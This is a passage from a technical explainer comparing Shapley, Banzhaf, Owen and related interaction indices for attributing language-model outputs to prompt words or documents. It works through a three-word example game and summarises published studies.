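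### Both values as best additive fits

Each value is also the answer to a prediction problem: find the single-player scores whose sums come closest to v over all coalitions. Marichal and Mathonet trace the Banzhaf version to Hammer and Holzman, who counted all coalitions equally and allowed any starting value b:

minimize the sum of [v(S) − b − (the scores of the players in S)]² over every S

The best scores are the Banzhaf values. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) proves this by representing each coalition as a row of numbers, with +½ for each player who is present and −½ for each who is absent. For any two players, the product of their numbers is +¼ in half of the coalitions and −¼ in the other half, so the products sum to zero. The best score for one player therefore does not depend on the scores of the others. It is the average of v over the coalitions with that player,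 minus the average over those without. For "never", v averages 0 over the four coalitions with the word and −0.5 over the four without it, so the Banzhaf value is 0.5.

The Shapley value solves a similar problem with two changes, which Marichal and Mathonet credit to Charnes and colleagues. The predictions must be exactly right for the empty and full inputs, and every other coalition has the weight

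(n − 1) / [(number of coalitions of size |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

These weights favor very small and very large coalitions only when there are more than three players. With three players, each of the six intermediate coalitions has weight 1/3. The two fits to the three-word game therefore differ only because the Shapley fit has to match the game's values for the empty and full coalitions exactly.

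| Words present | v | Banzhaf prediction (b = −1) | Shapley prediction (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| never | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| fails | −2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| impress | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| never, fails | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| never, impress | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| fails, impress | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| never, fails, impress | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |

The squared errors sum to 18 for the Banzhaf predictions and 44 for the Shapley predictions, giving R² values of 0.23 and −0.87. But the Banzhaf prediction for the full phrase, the only input the user wrote, is 0.5 instead of 3. The Shapley prediction for that phrase is correct, but those for "never impress" and "fails to impress" are each off by 4.

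The same least-squares idea extends to scores for pairs and larger sets, which leads to the Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf indices.

### Choosing how much of the prompt to keep

Marichal and Mathonet interpret a coalition's weight in the fit as the probability that it forms. If each player is present independently with probability p, the best score for a player is the sum of d(T) · p^(t−1) over the sets T that contain it, where d(T) is the dividend of T and t is its size. The factor p^(t−1) is the probability that the other t − 1 members are all present. Setting p = ½ gives the Banzhaf value. The scores approach leave-one-out scores as p approaches 1, and the players' own dividends as p approaches 0.

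| Probability p of keeping a word | never | fails | impress |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| 0.5 (Banzhaf) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.86 | 2.86 | 3.26 |
| near 1 (leave-one-out) | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| average over all p from 0 to 1 (Shapley) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The last row holds because the average of p^(t−1) between 0 and 1 is 1/t, which is the Shapley share. The Shapley value therefore averages a word's effect over all values of p, from its effect alone (p = 0) to its effect when all the other words are present (p = 1), which is what deleting the word measures. For "fails", the effect is negative below p = 0.58 and positive above it, and it averages to zero.

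An interpreter who knows how much of the prompt will normally be present doesn't have to use the Shapley or the Banzhaf value. To study what happens when a few words drop out of a long prompt, for example, they could set p, the probability of keeping each word, to 0.9 and get scores that suit this purpose better than either value.

### Merging two tokens into one

2-efficiency requires that when two players merge into one that is present or absent as a unit, the merged player's score equals the sum of the two original scores. This matters when a tokenizer splits a word in two.

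To see why the Banzhaf value meets this condition, take a set of t players that includes both of the merging ones. Before the merger, each gets 1/2^(t−1) of the set's dividend, so together they get 1/2^(t−2). After the merger, the set has t − 1 members, and the merged player also gets 1/2^(t−2). Under the Shapley value, the two together get 2/t before the merger and 1/(t − 1) after it, which are equal only when t is 2.

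We can test this by merging "never" and "fails" in the three-word game. The new game has two players, with v equal to −1 for "never fails", 2 for "impress" and 3 for both.

| Rule | never + fails, scored separately | never fails, scored as one | impress, before | impress, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Banzhaf | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

Adding up the Banzhaf scores of two tokens thus gives exactly the score that the whole word would have received. This is useful, but the guarantee doesn't cover the other players. Merging "never" and "fails" doubles the Banzhaf score of "impress" from 1.5 to 3. Before the merger, "impress" adds 2, 0, 0 and 4 to the four coalitions of the other words. Merging removes the two coalitions that contain only one of "never" and "fails", which are the two where "impress" adds 0.

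For the same reason, the guarantee does not extend to a word of three tokens. If the whole phrase were a single player, its score would be 3, but the three original Banzhaf scores sum to 1.5. Merging the first two tokens changes the third token's score, so after the next merger the original scores no longer sum to the merged player's score.

2-efficiency does not preserve the relative scores of words either. In the example of "not" and a "dreadful" split into two tokens, each of the three tokens has a Banzhaf value of 1/4. The two tokens of "dreadful" sum to 1/2, the same value the word would have as one player, but "not" gets 1/4 instead of the 1/2 it would get if "dreadful" were not split. "Dreadful" therefore appears twice as important as "not", as it does with Shapley values, and a heat map that colors words by their relative scores would show this distortion.

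### Do the rankings differ in practice?

The best-known early comparison concerns decision trees, not language models. In *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that both values rank features in the same order. For each of four datasets, on housing prices, health, insurance and flight delays, they trained one deep tree and an ensemble of boosted trees, which combines the outputs of many fairly shallow trees. They then counted the swaps needed to turn the Shapley ranking of the top ten features for a prediction into the Banzhaf ranking.

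| Dataset | Boosted trees: maximum depth | Boosted trees: average swaps | Single tree: depth setting | Single tree: average swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 6 | 1.05 | 10 | 1.73 |
| NHANES (health) | 4 | 0.34 | 40 | 4.33 |
| Health insurance | 4 | 0.73 | 60 | 6.79 |
| Flights | 10 | 3.08 | 100 | 6.39 |

For comparison, two random orders of the same ten items differ by about seven swaps on average. The rankings agree closely for the shallow ensembles and poorly for most of the deep trees. The swap count can exaggerate a disagreement, since moving one feature from tenth place to first takes nine swaps. However, the top three features also changed more in the deep trees.

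Karczmarz and colleagues blame numerical errors in the Shapley computation. In an artificial tree whose correct scores they knew, these errors swamped the Shapley values at a depth of about 50, while the Banzhaf errors stayed negligible. Two Shapley programs also gave visibly different answers for the same prediction in the insurance data. Their explanation is probably right but may be incomplete. A deeper tree can test more features on the way to a result, so it can have dividends for larger sets, which make the two values differ even when a program computes both perfectly. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from numerical error.

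Karczmarz and colleagues also prove that each feature's average absolute score over the whole dataset is the same under Shapley and Banzhaf values if the features are binary, all combinations of them are equally common, and changing a given feature from 0 to 1 always moves the output in the same direction. The theorem does not guarantee that the scores for any single prediction agree. Words such as "never" also violate the condition on direction, because they raise the output in some sentences and lower it in others.

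### When the output is noisy

A stronger argument for the Banzhaf value comes from research on training data. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, treat training examples as players and let v(S) be the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S. Training involves chance, so the same coalition can give a different accuracy each time. They scored 20 images, five of them with wrong labels, in five runs that differed only in the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for Banzhaf but close to zero for Shapley (0.038) and leave-one-out (0.001).

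To explain this, Wang and Jia define a safety margin. Take two players whose effects differ by at least τ on average at every coalition size. The safety margin is the smallest amount of noise that can reverse their order, with the noise measured as the square root of the sum of squared errors over all coalitions. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of any semivalue:

| Rule | Safety margin | 3 players | 10 players | 20 players |
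|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | τ | τ | τ | τ |
| Shapley | τ(n − 1) / √(the sum of 1/C(n−2, k) for k from 0 to n − 2) | 1.4τ | 5.8τ | 13τ |
| Banzhaf | τ · 2^(n/2 − 1) | 1.4τ | 16τ | 512τ |

Here C(n−2, k) is the number of ways to choose k players from n − 2. Intuitively, noise does the most damage where a rule puts the most weight. A single bad measurement of the input with one player removed can reverse a leave-one-out ranking. The Banzhaf value spreads its weight evenly across coalitions, so noise has to affect many of them in the same direction to reverse its ranking.

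The exponential gap partly reflects how Wang and Jia add up the noise. If the noise shifts every coalition's value by less than τ/2, none of the three rules can reverse the order of two players, because the difference between their scores is always a weighted average of differences that are at least τ before the noise. The Banzhaf value has an advantage when errors are concentrated in a few coalitions, or when they are independent and so cancel out over many. Wang and Jia acknowledge that their guarantee concerns the worst case, which may be too pessimistic when the source of the noise is known.

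A more stable ranking is not always more useful. Wang and Jia flipped the labels of 10% of the training examples in 13 datasets and tried to find them by their low scores. The Banzhaf value beat the Shapley value on eight datasets, tied on one and lost on four. Some of the losses were large. On a fraud dataset, the F1 score was 0.47 for Banzhaf and 0.65 for Shapley. F1 combines the share of flipped labels that a method finds with the share of its flagged examples that were actually flipped.

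How much of this carries over to prompts depends on the value function. If v is the log-probability of a fixed answer, running the same model again on the same reduced prompt gives nearly the same number, so there is little noise. If v compares freshly generated answers, or if the analyst fills gaps with sampled words, repeated runs can differ considerably. The Banzhaf value's robustness should help most there, but the experiments on training data do not test these cases.

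### Estimating the values from fewer runs

With more than about 20 players, an analyst has to estimate both values from a sample of coalitions. A player's Banzhaf value is the average of v over coalitions that include the player minus the average over coalitions that don't, so every run of the model helps to estimate every player's score. Wang and Jia call this maximum sample reuse and prove that no other semivalue has an estimator of this simple form.

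In their test on an artificial dataset with ten players, sample reuse was more accurate than estimating each player separately. Liu and colleagues found the opposite on eight datasets with 8 to 241 features. With 20 runs per feature, the median squared error, relative to the size of the true scores, was 0.037 to 0.055 for sample reuse and 0.002 to 0.017 for separate estimates. This is likely because separate estimates compare two coalitions that differ in one player, so whatever the coalitions have in common cancels out. Sample reuse instead compares averages over unrelated coalitions.

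Their own method, Kernel Banzhaf, fits the least-squares problem to random coalitions, each paired with its complement. Its median error was at most 0.0012 on every dataset, though the datasets were tables, not text. At 20 runs per player, a 400-word review would need 8,000 runs of the model, which is feasible for a small model and a single explanation. The error bound Liu and colleagues prove is also weaker for games far from additive, where the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf matters.

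### Exact values for four prompt fields

Attribution values can be computed exactly when a prompt is grouped into a few large fields. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) studied anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it. The prompts followed a classic experiment in which a roulette wheel lands on 10 or 65 before people estimate a percentage. Each prompt had four fields: the scene, a question comparing the percentage with the anchor, a question asking for the best guess, and the anchor itself. Four players form only 16 coalitions, so Valencia-Clavijo could run all of them on six small open models, using the log-probability of each answer from 0% to 100% as v.

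The paper calls its scores Shapley values, but its formula takes the plain mean of the anchor's contributions over all coalitions of the other fields, which is the Banzhaf value. With four fields, the Shapley value would give a weight of 1/4 to what the anchor adds to an empty prompt, 1/4 to what it adds to the complete rest of the prompt, and 1/12 to each of the six cases in between. The Banzhaf value gives each of the eight cases a weight of 1/8. The two values therefore differ when three or four fields act jointly, which is plausible for a question that makes sense only when its parts appear together.

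In most variations, the high anchor raised the models' expected answers, but the anchor's score did not always increase. On one question, Gemma-2B's expected answer rose by 28.7 percentage points and the anchor's average score rose by 2.45, which multiplies the odds by about 11.5. In GPT-Neo-125M, the expected answer also rose in most variations, typically by 4 to 10 points, but the anchor's score usually fell.

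Valencia-Clavijo treats this mismatch as a sign that attributions are fragile. A simpler explanation may be that the study averages the anchor's score over all 101 answers. If a high anchor makes "70%" more likely and "10%" less likely by the same amount in log-probability, the expected answer rises but the average score does not change. A Shapley value would have the same problem. A value function based on the expected answer, or on the difference in log-probability between a high and a low answer, would measure anchoring better than a different rule for averaging over coalitions.

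### What speaks for each value

The best reason to choose the Shapley value is that it preserves effects that require many inputs together. If an answer depends on ten facts that are useless unless all are present, the Shapley value gives each fact a tenth of the effect, while the Banzhaf value gives each 1/512, and a reader could easily conclude that none of them mattered. Long chains of reasoning and passages with several necessary conditions may well behave like this.

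Rescaling the Banzhaf values can make them add up to the full output, but it creates other problems. In the three-word game, doubling them gives 1, −1 and 3, which sum to the required 3. But the scaling factor differs from game to game, so the rescaled scores no longer satisfy linearity. They are also undefined when the Banzhaf values sum to zero, and their signs flip when that sum and the full output have opposite signs.

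Karczmarz and colleagues object that the Shapley value is defined using orders in which features arrive, although order is irrelevant to a model that receives a person's sex and age. This objection is weak because the Shapley value can also be defined without orders, by averaging a player's expected contribution over different probabilities of keeping each of the other players. They make a better positive case for the Banzhaf value, which is easy to state and check because it is the expected change in the output when a player joins a random coalition. It also gives the best additive predictions for random masks and resists noise, and its scores for two tokens add up to the score of the word they form.

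These advantages depend on the assumption that a prompt with half its content missing is a sensible test case. This is often true when the inputs are separate documents, because a search system might have retrieved a different half, but usually not when they are the words of a sentence. The Shapley value only partly fixes this, because it gives nearly empty sentences as much weight as nearly complete ones. Scores with p around 0.9, which keep about 90% of the words on average, stay closer to text that people write.

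With ten or fewer players, the analyst can avoid much of the problem by running the model on every coalition, which takes at most 1,024 runs. The same runs give both values, the leave-one-out scores and every dividend. If the Shapley and Banzhaf values differ noticeably, the prompt contains joint effects of three or more players, and the analyst should report those effects separately instead of folding them into single-player scores.

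## When should inputs be grouped, and what does the Owen value add?

Text has nested units. A tokenizer may split a word into pieces, words form phrases, and a search assistant's prompt may hold ten documents of several sentences each. Treating every token as a separate player creates coalitions that nobody would write, such as one that contains "dread" but not "ful". Grouping tokens avoids many of these coalitions, but the choice of groups can change the scores more than the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf values does.

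The simpler of two ways to group inputs is to treat each group as a single player that is present or absent as a whole. Three documents then have eight coalitions, however long they are, and each document gets one score, but its words get no scores of their own. The Owen value keeps the words as players. It gives each document a total and divides that total among the document's words.

### Two rounds of sharing

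Guillermo Owen published the value in 1977. It suits negotiations in which players with common interests bargain as a bloc, or "union". To compute it, put the groups in a random order, then put the members of each group in a random order, and let the players join in that sequence. Each group finishes arriving before the next one starts. A player's Owen value is its average marginal contribution over all such orders. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, give the formula in this form:

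Owenᵢ = the sum of [|R|! · (m − |R| − 1)! / m!] · [|S|! · (b − |S| − 1)! / b!] · [v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S)] over every R and S

Here m is the number of groups and b is the size of i's own group. R is any selection of the other groups, Q contains all the players in the groups in R, and S is any subset of i's group without i. The two factorial factors are Shapley weights, one for the groups and one for the members of i's group. The Owen value equals the ordinary Shapley value if every player forms its own group or if all players are in one group.

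The Owen values of a group's members always add up to the Shapley value that the group would get as a single player. If each word is a group, splitting a word into tokens therefore changes neither its total nor the other words' scores, as long as v stays the same for coalitions of whole words. The Banzhaf value's 2-efficiency covers only words split in two and doesn't protect the other words' scores. In the earlier example of "not" and a "dreadful" split in two, the Shapley value gives each of the three tokens 1/3, so "dreadful" gets 2/3 in total. The Owen value gives "not" 1/2 and each token of "dreadful" 1/4, so "dreadful" gets 1/2 in total, as it would if the tokenizer had left it whole.

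The Owen value satisfies efficiency, the dummy axiom and linearity. Symmetry holds only in restricted forms: interchangeable members of the same group get equal scores, and interchangeable groups get equal totals. Interchangeable players in different groups can get different scores. For example, "not" and the first token of "dreadful" have the same effect on v, but "not" gets 1/2 and the token gets 1/4. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, describe full symmetry as fair treatment of the features. Giving it up seems right for pieces of words, because the number of pieces is an arbitrary result of tokenization, but is harder to defend when the players are documents.

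Owen proved that the Owen value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, additivity, the null axiom and the two restricted symmetries. According to He and colleagues, Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya later replaced additivity and the null axiom with marginality, which makes a player's score depend only on that player's marginal contributions. An analyst who finds additivity hard to justify can therefore derive the Owen value using marginality instead.

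### Three words, three groupings

Suppose "never" and "fails" form a group and "impress" stands alone. The group totals are the Shapley values from the merged game, 0 for "never fails" and 3 for "impress". Within the group, each of the four marginal contributions of "never" now has a weight of 1/4, which gives "never" 0.5 and leaves −0.5 for "fails".

If "never" instead stands alone and "fails" and "impress" form a block, "never" joins either before or after the block, adding −1 or +5. It therefore gets the average, 2. The block gets 1, which its members share as −0.5 and 1.5.

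| Groups | never | fails | impress |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (Shapley) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| {never, fails}, {impress} | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| {never}, {fails, impress} | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| {never, impress}, {fails} | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The score of "never" rises from 0.5 to 2 between the second and third rows, although the sentence, the model's outputs and the baseline are the same. The score of "fails" changes sign in the last row.

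Dividends explain the pattern. The Owen value divides the dividend of a set T equally among the groups that T reaches into, and then equally among T's members in each group:

Owenᵢ = the sum of d(T) / (g · k) over every set T that contains i

where g is the number of groups with a member in T, and k is the number of T's members in i's group. For a pair, g · k is 2 whether the two players share a group or not. Grouping can therefore change a score only through dividends of three or more players, as with the difference between the Shapley and Banzhaf values. In the three-word game, the word that stands alone gets half of the 6 and the two grouped words get a quarter each. If a prompt has only single-word and pairwise effects, every grouping gives the same scores.

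### Who may choose the groups?

Players in a negotiation choose their own partners, but the analyst has to choose how to group words. In the three-word game, two groupings are defensible. Readers understand the double negative "never fails" as a unit, but "fails to impress" is also a natural phrase, and "never" negates all of it. One grouping makes "never" look four times as important as the other does.

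When a positive joint effect needs several players, a player gets more credit by being outside the others' group. Suppose an answer needs three documents, two of them from the same website. Without groups, each document gets 1/3 of the credit. Grouping by website gives 1/4 to each of the two from the same site and 1/2 to the third. Paying publishers according to these scores would likely lead to disputes about what counts as one source.

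Groups can be derived from the model's own behavior. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that repeatedly splits a text at the point where the two sides interact least. This keeps strongly interacting words together, but it makes the rule nonlinear, because a different v produces different groups. The scores for two outputs then no longer add up to the scores for their sum.

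The safest groups are ones that exist before anyone computes a score, such as the tokens of a word or the text of a document. Phrases are less safe because two parsers may divide a sentence differently. Where several groupings are reasonable, the analyst should report the range of values each input receives across them. In the three-word game, the value of "never" is positive under every grouping, ranging from 0.5 to 2, but the sign of the value of "fails" depends on the grouping.

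### Groups within groups

Eyal Winter extended the Owen value to level structures, in which groups contain smaller groups. The random order then applies at every level, for example to documents first, then to the sentences in each document, then to the words in each sentence. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026), a study of image explanations, works through a case with eight players. Players 1 and 2 form a pair inside a group of four, and the other four players form a second group. For player 1, only three things can be present or absent: player 2, the other pair in the same group, and the whole second group. Player 1 therefore has eight marginal contributions to average, compared with 128 for the Shapley value.

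The saving is smaller when the analyst wants scores for every player, because each one needs its own coalitions. It is still large:

| Players | Arrangement | All coalitions | Coalitions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | two pairs | 16 | 12 |
| 8 | halved three times | 256 | 44 |
| 9 | three groups of three | 512 | 80 |
| 100 | ten groups of ten | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 5.2 million |
| 1,024 | halved ten times | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 699,052 |

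Nine players in three groups of three can form 8 coalitions made up only of whole groups. Another 72 coalitions have exactly one incomplete group, because there are three choices of group, six ways to fill it partly, and four combinations of the other two. Merging each group into a single player would need only the first 8.

Rashid and colleagues show that each further level of halving roughly quadruples the number of model runs. Each level also doubles the number of players, so the number of runs grows only with the square of the number of players. This makes exact values feasible for a sentence, though not for a long prompt. Rashid and colleagues call the growth exponential, which is correct relative to the number of levels.

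The SHAP software handles long inputs with its partition explainer. As Rashid and colleagues describe it, the explainer starts with the whole input as one block, then repeatedly takes the block with the highest total and splits it in two. Each split takes two model runs. When the budget runs out, the members of an unsplit block share its total equally.

In the three-word game, this shortcut can hide words that offset each other. After the first split, "never fails" has a total of 0 and "impress" has 3. If the explainer stops there, it reports 0 for both "never" and "fails", and a user cannot tell these zeros from measured ones. The explainer also gives this block the lowest priority for splitting because its total is low, even though adding "never" to the other two words raises the output by 5.

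### Banzhaf weights for grouped players

In 1982, Owen defined a grouped version of the Banzhaf value, called the Banzhaf-Owen value. It uses the same marginal contributions as the Owen value but weights them all equally. With m groups and b members in the input's own group, each contribution has weight 1/2^(m−1) × 1/2^(b−1). In the three-word game, the two values agree under all three groupings in which two words share a group, because Shapley and Banzhaf weights are the same for two players.

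*Necessary players and values* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, García-Jurado and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Banzhaf-Owen value does not guarantee that a group's total equals what the group would get as a single player. Suppose a tokenizer splits "dreadful" into three tokens, and the model returns 1 only when all three and "not" are present. With the three tokens grouped, the Banzhaf-Owen value gives "not" 1/2 and each of the three tokens 1/8. The word's total is 3/8, but it would get 1/2 as a single player.

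The same paper derives both the Owen value and the Banzhaf-Owen value from additivity, the null axiom and a third condition about necessary players, without whom v is always zero. The Banzhaf-Owen value assigns such a player the unweighted average of v over the permitted coalitions that contain it. The Owen value takes the sizes of those coalitions into account. A question in a prompt may be close to a necessary player, since the model rarely produces the answer from the documents alone.

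The symmetric coalitional Banzhaf value, introduced in 2002, restores the group totals by using Banzhaf weights between groups and Shapley weights within them. It suits prompts with retrieved documents better than using either set of weights at both levels, because a prompt with a random half of the documents is realistic and the word scores in each document still add up to the document's score.

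### Methods for text

Several tools for language models work from large units to small ones, but they do not all compute an Owen value.

| Method | How it groups text | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP's partition explainer | nested spans of tokens | nested Owen value, cut off by a budget |
| TextGenSHAP | passages, sentences, words | a voting version of the nested Owen value |
| MExGen | paragraphs, sentences, phrases, words | a new set of single-level scores at each stage |
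| SyntaxShap | levels of a grammatical tree | an average over permitted coalitions, with no group totals |

TextGenSHAP adds passages in random order. Most join whole, but passages that scored above a threshold in an earlier round join piece by piece, with their pieces also in random order. The same orders define the nested Owen value, but TextGenSHAP scores units differently. The model writes an answer for each coalition, and a unit gets a point for an answer if adding that unit makes the model switch to it. The method subtracts nothing when the model drops an answer, so an answer that appears, disappears and returns adds two points in total, and the scores do not satisfy efficiency.

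Enouen and colleagues timed the method on questions with ten documents, using 100 random orders and a single GPU. With the T5-XXL model, ordinary token-level Shapley sampling took 20.3 hours per example. Splitting only the important passages into tokens cut this to 2 to 4.8 hours, depending on the thresholds. A decoding shortcut that first checks answers the model has already given reduced it further, to 1.1 to 4.2 hours. Grouping therefore accounted for most of the time saved with this model.

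Enouen and colleagues also used passage scores to reorder search results. On the Natural Questions dataset, the area under the recall curve rose from 84.2 to 88.5 with Shapley weights, and Banzhaf weights did equally well. On MIRACL, another retrieval dataset, Shapley weights lowered it from 80.2 to 77.3, while a version that kept each passage with a probability of 10% raised it to 82.4. They blame the drop on missing relevance labels, and all the versions improved on the baseline once they added model-generated labels. The experiment supports scoring passages as single players, but it does not test how the method divides a passage's score among its words.

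MExGen starts a new game each time it splits units. The new phrases and the remaining sentences become equal players, so the phrase scores need not add up to the original sentence's score. MExGen computes the scores by leave-one-out or by one of two sampling methods that take little compute. C-LIME fits an additive model to versions of the input with at most two or three units missing, and L-SHAP averages a unit's contributions while removing only nearby units.

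Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared these options with the partition explainer on eight combinations of model and dataset. They deleted the top-ranked text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. All three versions of MExGen beat the partition explainer on seven of the eight. With Llama-3 on a question-answering dataset, the areas under the curve were 54.9 to 57.0 for MExGen and 38.5 for the partition explainer. These results are good evidence for MExGen but weak evidence against the Owen value, because the two systems also split the text differently and a test that deletes little text favors scores computed from small deletions. Plain leave-one-out came close to the best result in most cases.

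*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it modifies, to determine which coalitions are permitted. A permitted coalition contains every word above some level of the tree, plus any selection of words at that level. Each word's score is the plain average of its contributions to the permitted coalitions at its own level and above.

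In "never fails to impress", a parser would put "fails" at the top and the other two words below it. "Fails" can join only the empty coalition, so it gets −2. "Never" can join the empty coalition, "fails", or "fails" and "impress", so it gets (−1 + 1 + 5)/3 = 1.67. "Impress" gets (2 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2. The scores sum to 1.67 instead of 3. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not satisfy efficiency and satisfies symmetry only within a level. For next-word predictions by GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they report more coherent explanations than those from other Shapley-based methods, meaning that the explanations of two similar sentences differ when the predictions do. A weighted variant divides each score by the word's level, on the assumption that words near the top matter more. Its scores are not evidence that a model relies on the main verb, because the weights already favor that verb.

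### Fixed groups against groups that follow the data

Images provide the clearest comparison of ways to choose groups. The partition explainer halves an image into rectangles, regardless of its content. ShapBPT starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges neighboring regions, giving priority to those with similar colors. Both methods apply the same nested Owen formula with the same budget of 100, 500 or 1,000 model runs, so the comparison mainly tests the choice of groups.

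Rashid and colleagues ran seven experiments on classification, object detection, facial features and defects in hazelnuts. Groups that followed the image did better overall than rectangles at finding regions that change the model's output and matching the object's outline. Exceptions included the standard test with 574 photographs, where rectangles did slightly better when the top-ranked pixels were added to an empty image. In a separate study, 20 people ranked four kinds of explanation for four images each. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings and the rectangular version in 6%.

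Matching an object's outline is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, because regions that follow visible edges will fit the outline well even if the model relies on the background. But the benefit does depend on the image content. When Rashid and colleagues removed color from the merging rule, the best overlap with the outline fell by 24%.

One of the seven experiments helps explain the gain by replacing the neural network with a simple formula that returns the fraction of the object's pixels that are present. This game is additive, so all its joint dividends are zero, and the exact Owen value is the same for every grouping. ShapBPT still beat the rectangles at every budget. That advantage can only come from blocks that are still unsplit when the runs are used up, because sharing a block's total equally is exact if the block lies entirely inside the object but introduces error if it straddles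 the edge, as a rectangle can. For text, this suggests that when the budget is tight, it helps to choose blocks whose words are likely to have similar scores. If the budget allows exact values, the choice of grouping has to depend on the question the analyst wants to answer.

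## Which interaction index should be used when inputs act jointly?

The Shapley value splits the three-word dividend of 6 into three parts of 2, which hides that the effect is joint. An interaction index keeps some of this information by scoring sets of players as well as single players. Its order is the size of the largest set it scores, so an index of order 2 gives the three-word game six scores, one for each word and one for each pair.

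### Why the four axioms no longer settle the matter

Shapley's axioms extend easily to pairs. Linearity stays the same. Symmetry requires interchangeable players to get equal scores, both alone and when paired with the same third player. Under the dummy axiom, a player who always adds the same amount gets that amount, and every pair containing that player gets zero. Efficiency requires the scores of all players and pairs to sum to v(P) − v(∅).

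Only the Shapley value meets all four conditions when scores go to single inputs alone, but many indices meet them when pairs get scores too. For example, if we treat the dividend of 6 as a game of its own and score only words, each word must get 2. If each word gets x and each pair gets y, efficiency requires only that 3x + 3y = 6. An index could then have x = 0 and y = 2, x = −1 and y = 3, or any other combination with x + y = 2.

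Each index therefore needs a further condition, and researchers disagree about which one. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) calls the definition of a unique Shapley interaction index an open question. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) describes each method as a policy for distributing dividends, which it calls synergies, and concludes that the right policy depends on the goal.

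All five indices in the next table satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. The table follows *Faith-Shap* (Che-Ping Tsai, Chih-Kuan Yeh and Pradeep Ravikumar), which introduced the last two indices under these names.

| Index | Efficiency | 2-efficiency | Recursive axiom | Interaction distribution | Best polynomial fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | no | no | yes | no | no |
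| Banzhaf interaction | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Faith-Shap | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Faith-Banzhaf | no | yes | no | no | yes |

### Shapley and Banzhaf interaction: compare two games

The oldest approach averages the discrete derivative of a pair over the coalitions of the other players. Marichal and Mathonet trace it to Owen, who called it the "co-value" of two players. Grabisch and Roubens later extended it to sets of any size and derived it from the recursive axiom. Under this axiom, the score of a pair i and j equals the score of i when j is always present minus the score of i when j is always absent.

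In the three-word game, "never" has a Shapley value of 3 if "fails" is always present and −2 if it is always absent. The Shapley interaction score of the pair is therefore 3 − (−2) = 5. In general, with s players in S and t in T:

Shapley interaction: the sum of [|T|! · (n − t − s)! / (n − s + 1)!] · (derivative of S at T) over every T that shares no player with S

Banzhaf interaction: the sum of [1 / 2ⁿ⁻ˢ] · (derivative of S at T) over the same sets T

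The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction scores are both simpler when written in terms of dividends. The Shapley score of S is the sum of d(T) / (t − s + 1) over every T that contains S, and the Banzhaf score is the sum of d(T) / 2^(t−s) over the same sets. For "never" and "fails", both scores are 2 + 6/2 = 5. For each of the other two pairs, both are −2 + 6/2 = 1.

Adding these scores together to predict the output counts the same joint effects repeatedly. The Shapley interaction scores for single words are the Shapley values, which already sum to 3, the value of the whole phrase. The pair scores add another 7, for a total of 10. The dividend of 6 alone contributes 2 to each word and 3 to each pair, or 15 altogether. An analyst can still use the pair scores to find the strongest interactions or to see whether two words reinforce each other.

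The Banzhaf version extends 2-efficiency to pairs. If "never" and "fails" merge into one player, that player's interaction with "impress" is 2, the sum of their separate scores of 1 each. Splitting a word into two tokens therefore divides its interaction with any other word between the tokens but doesn't change the total.

### Shapley-Taylor: keep large effects out of small sets

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) restores efficiency and replaces the recursive axiom with one called interaction distribution. This axiom applies to unanimity games, in which a coalition has value only if it contains every member of some fixed set T. In such a game, a proper subset S of T must get a score of zero unless S has the largest size that the index scores.

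At order k, this leaves only one way to distribute the dividends:

If S has fewer than k players: d(S)

If S has exactly k players: the sum of d(T) / C(t, k) over every T that contains S

Here C(t, k) is the number of k-player sets in T. At order 2, each word's score is just its own dividend, which gives −1, −2 and 2. The three pairs share the 6 equally, so their scores are 2 + 2 = 4, −2 + 2 = 0 and −2 + 2 = 0. The six scores add up to 3.

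Adding the players in random order gives the same scores. A pair's score is its average discrete derivative just before the first of the two joins. "Fails" joins before both "never" and "impress" in a third of the orders. The derivative of "never" and "impress" is 4 with "fails" present and −2 without it, so their score is (1/3)(4) + (2/3)(−2) = 0.

### Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf: fit the outputs

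Tsai and colleagues start from the fact that the Shapley and Banzhaf values are best additive fits. They add a term for each larger set up to the chosen order k and look for the scores that minimize

the sum of w(S) · [v(S) − (the scores of all sets inside S with at most k players)]² over every coalition S

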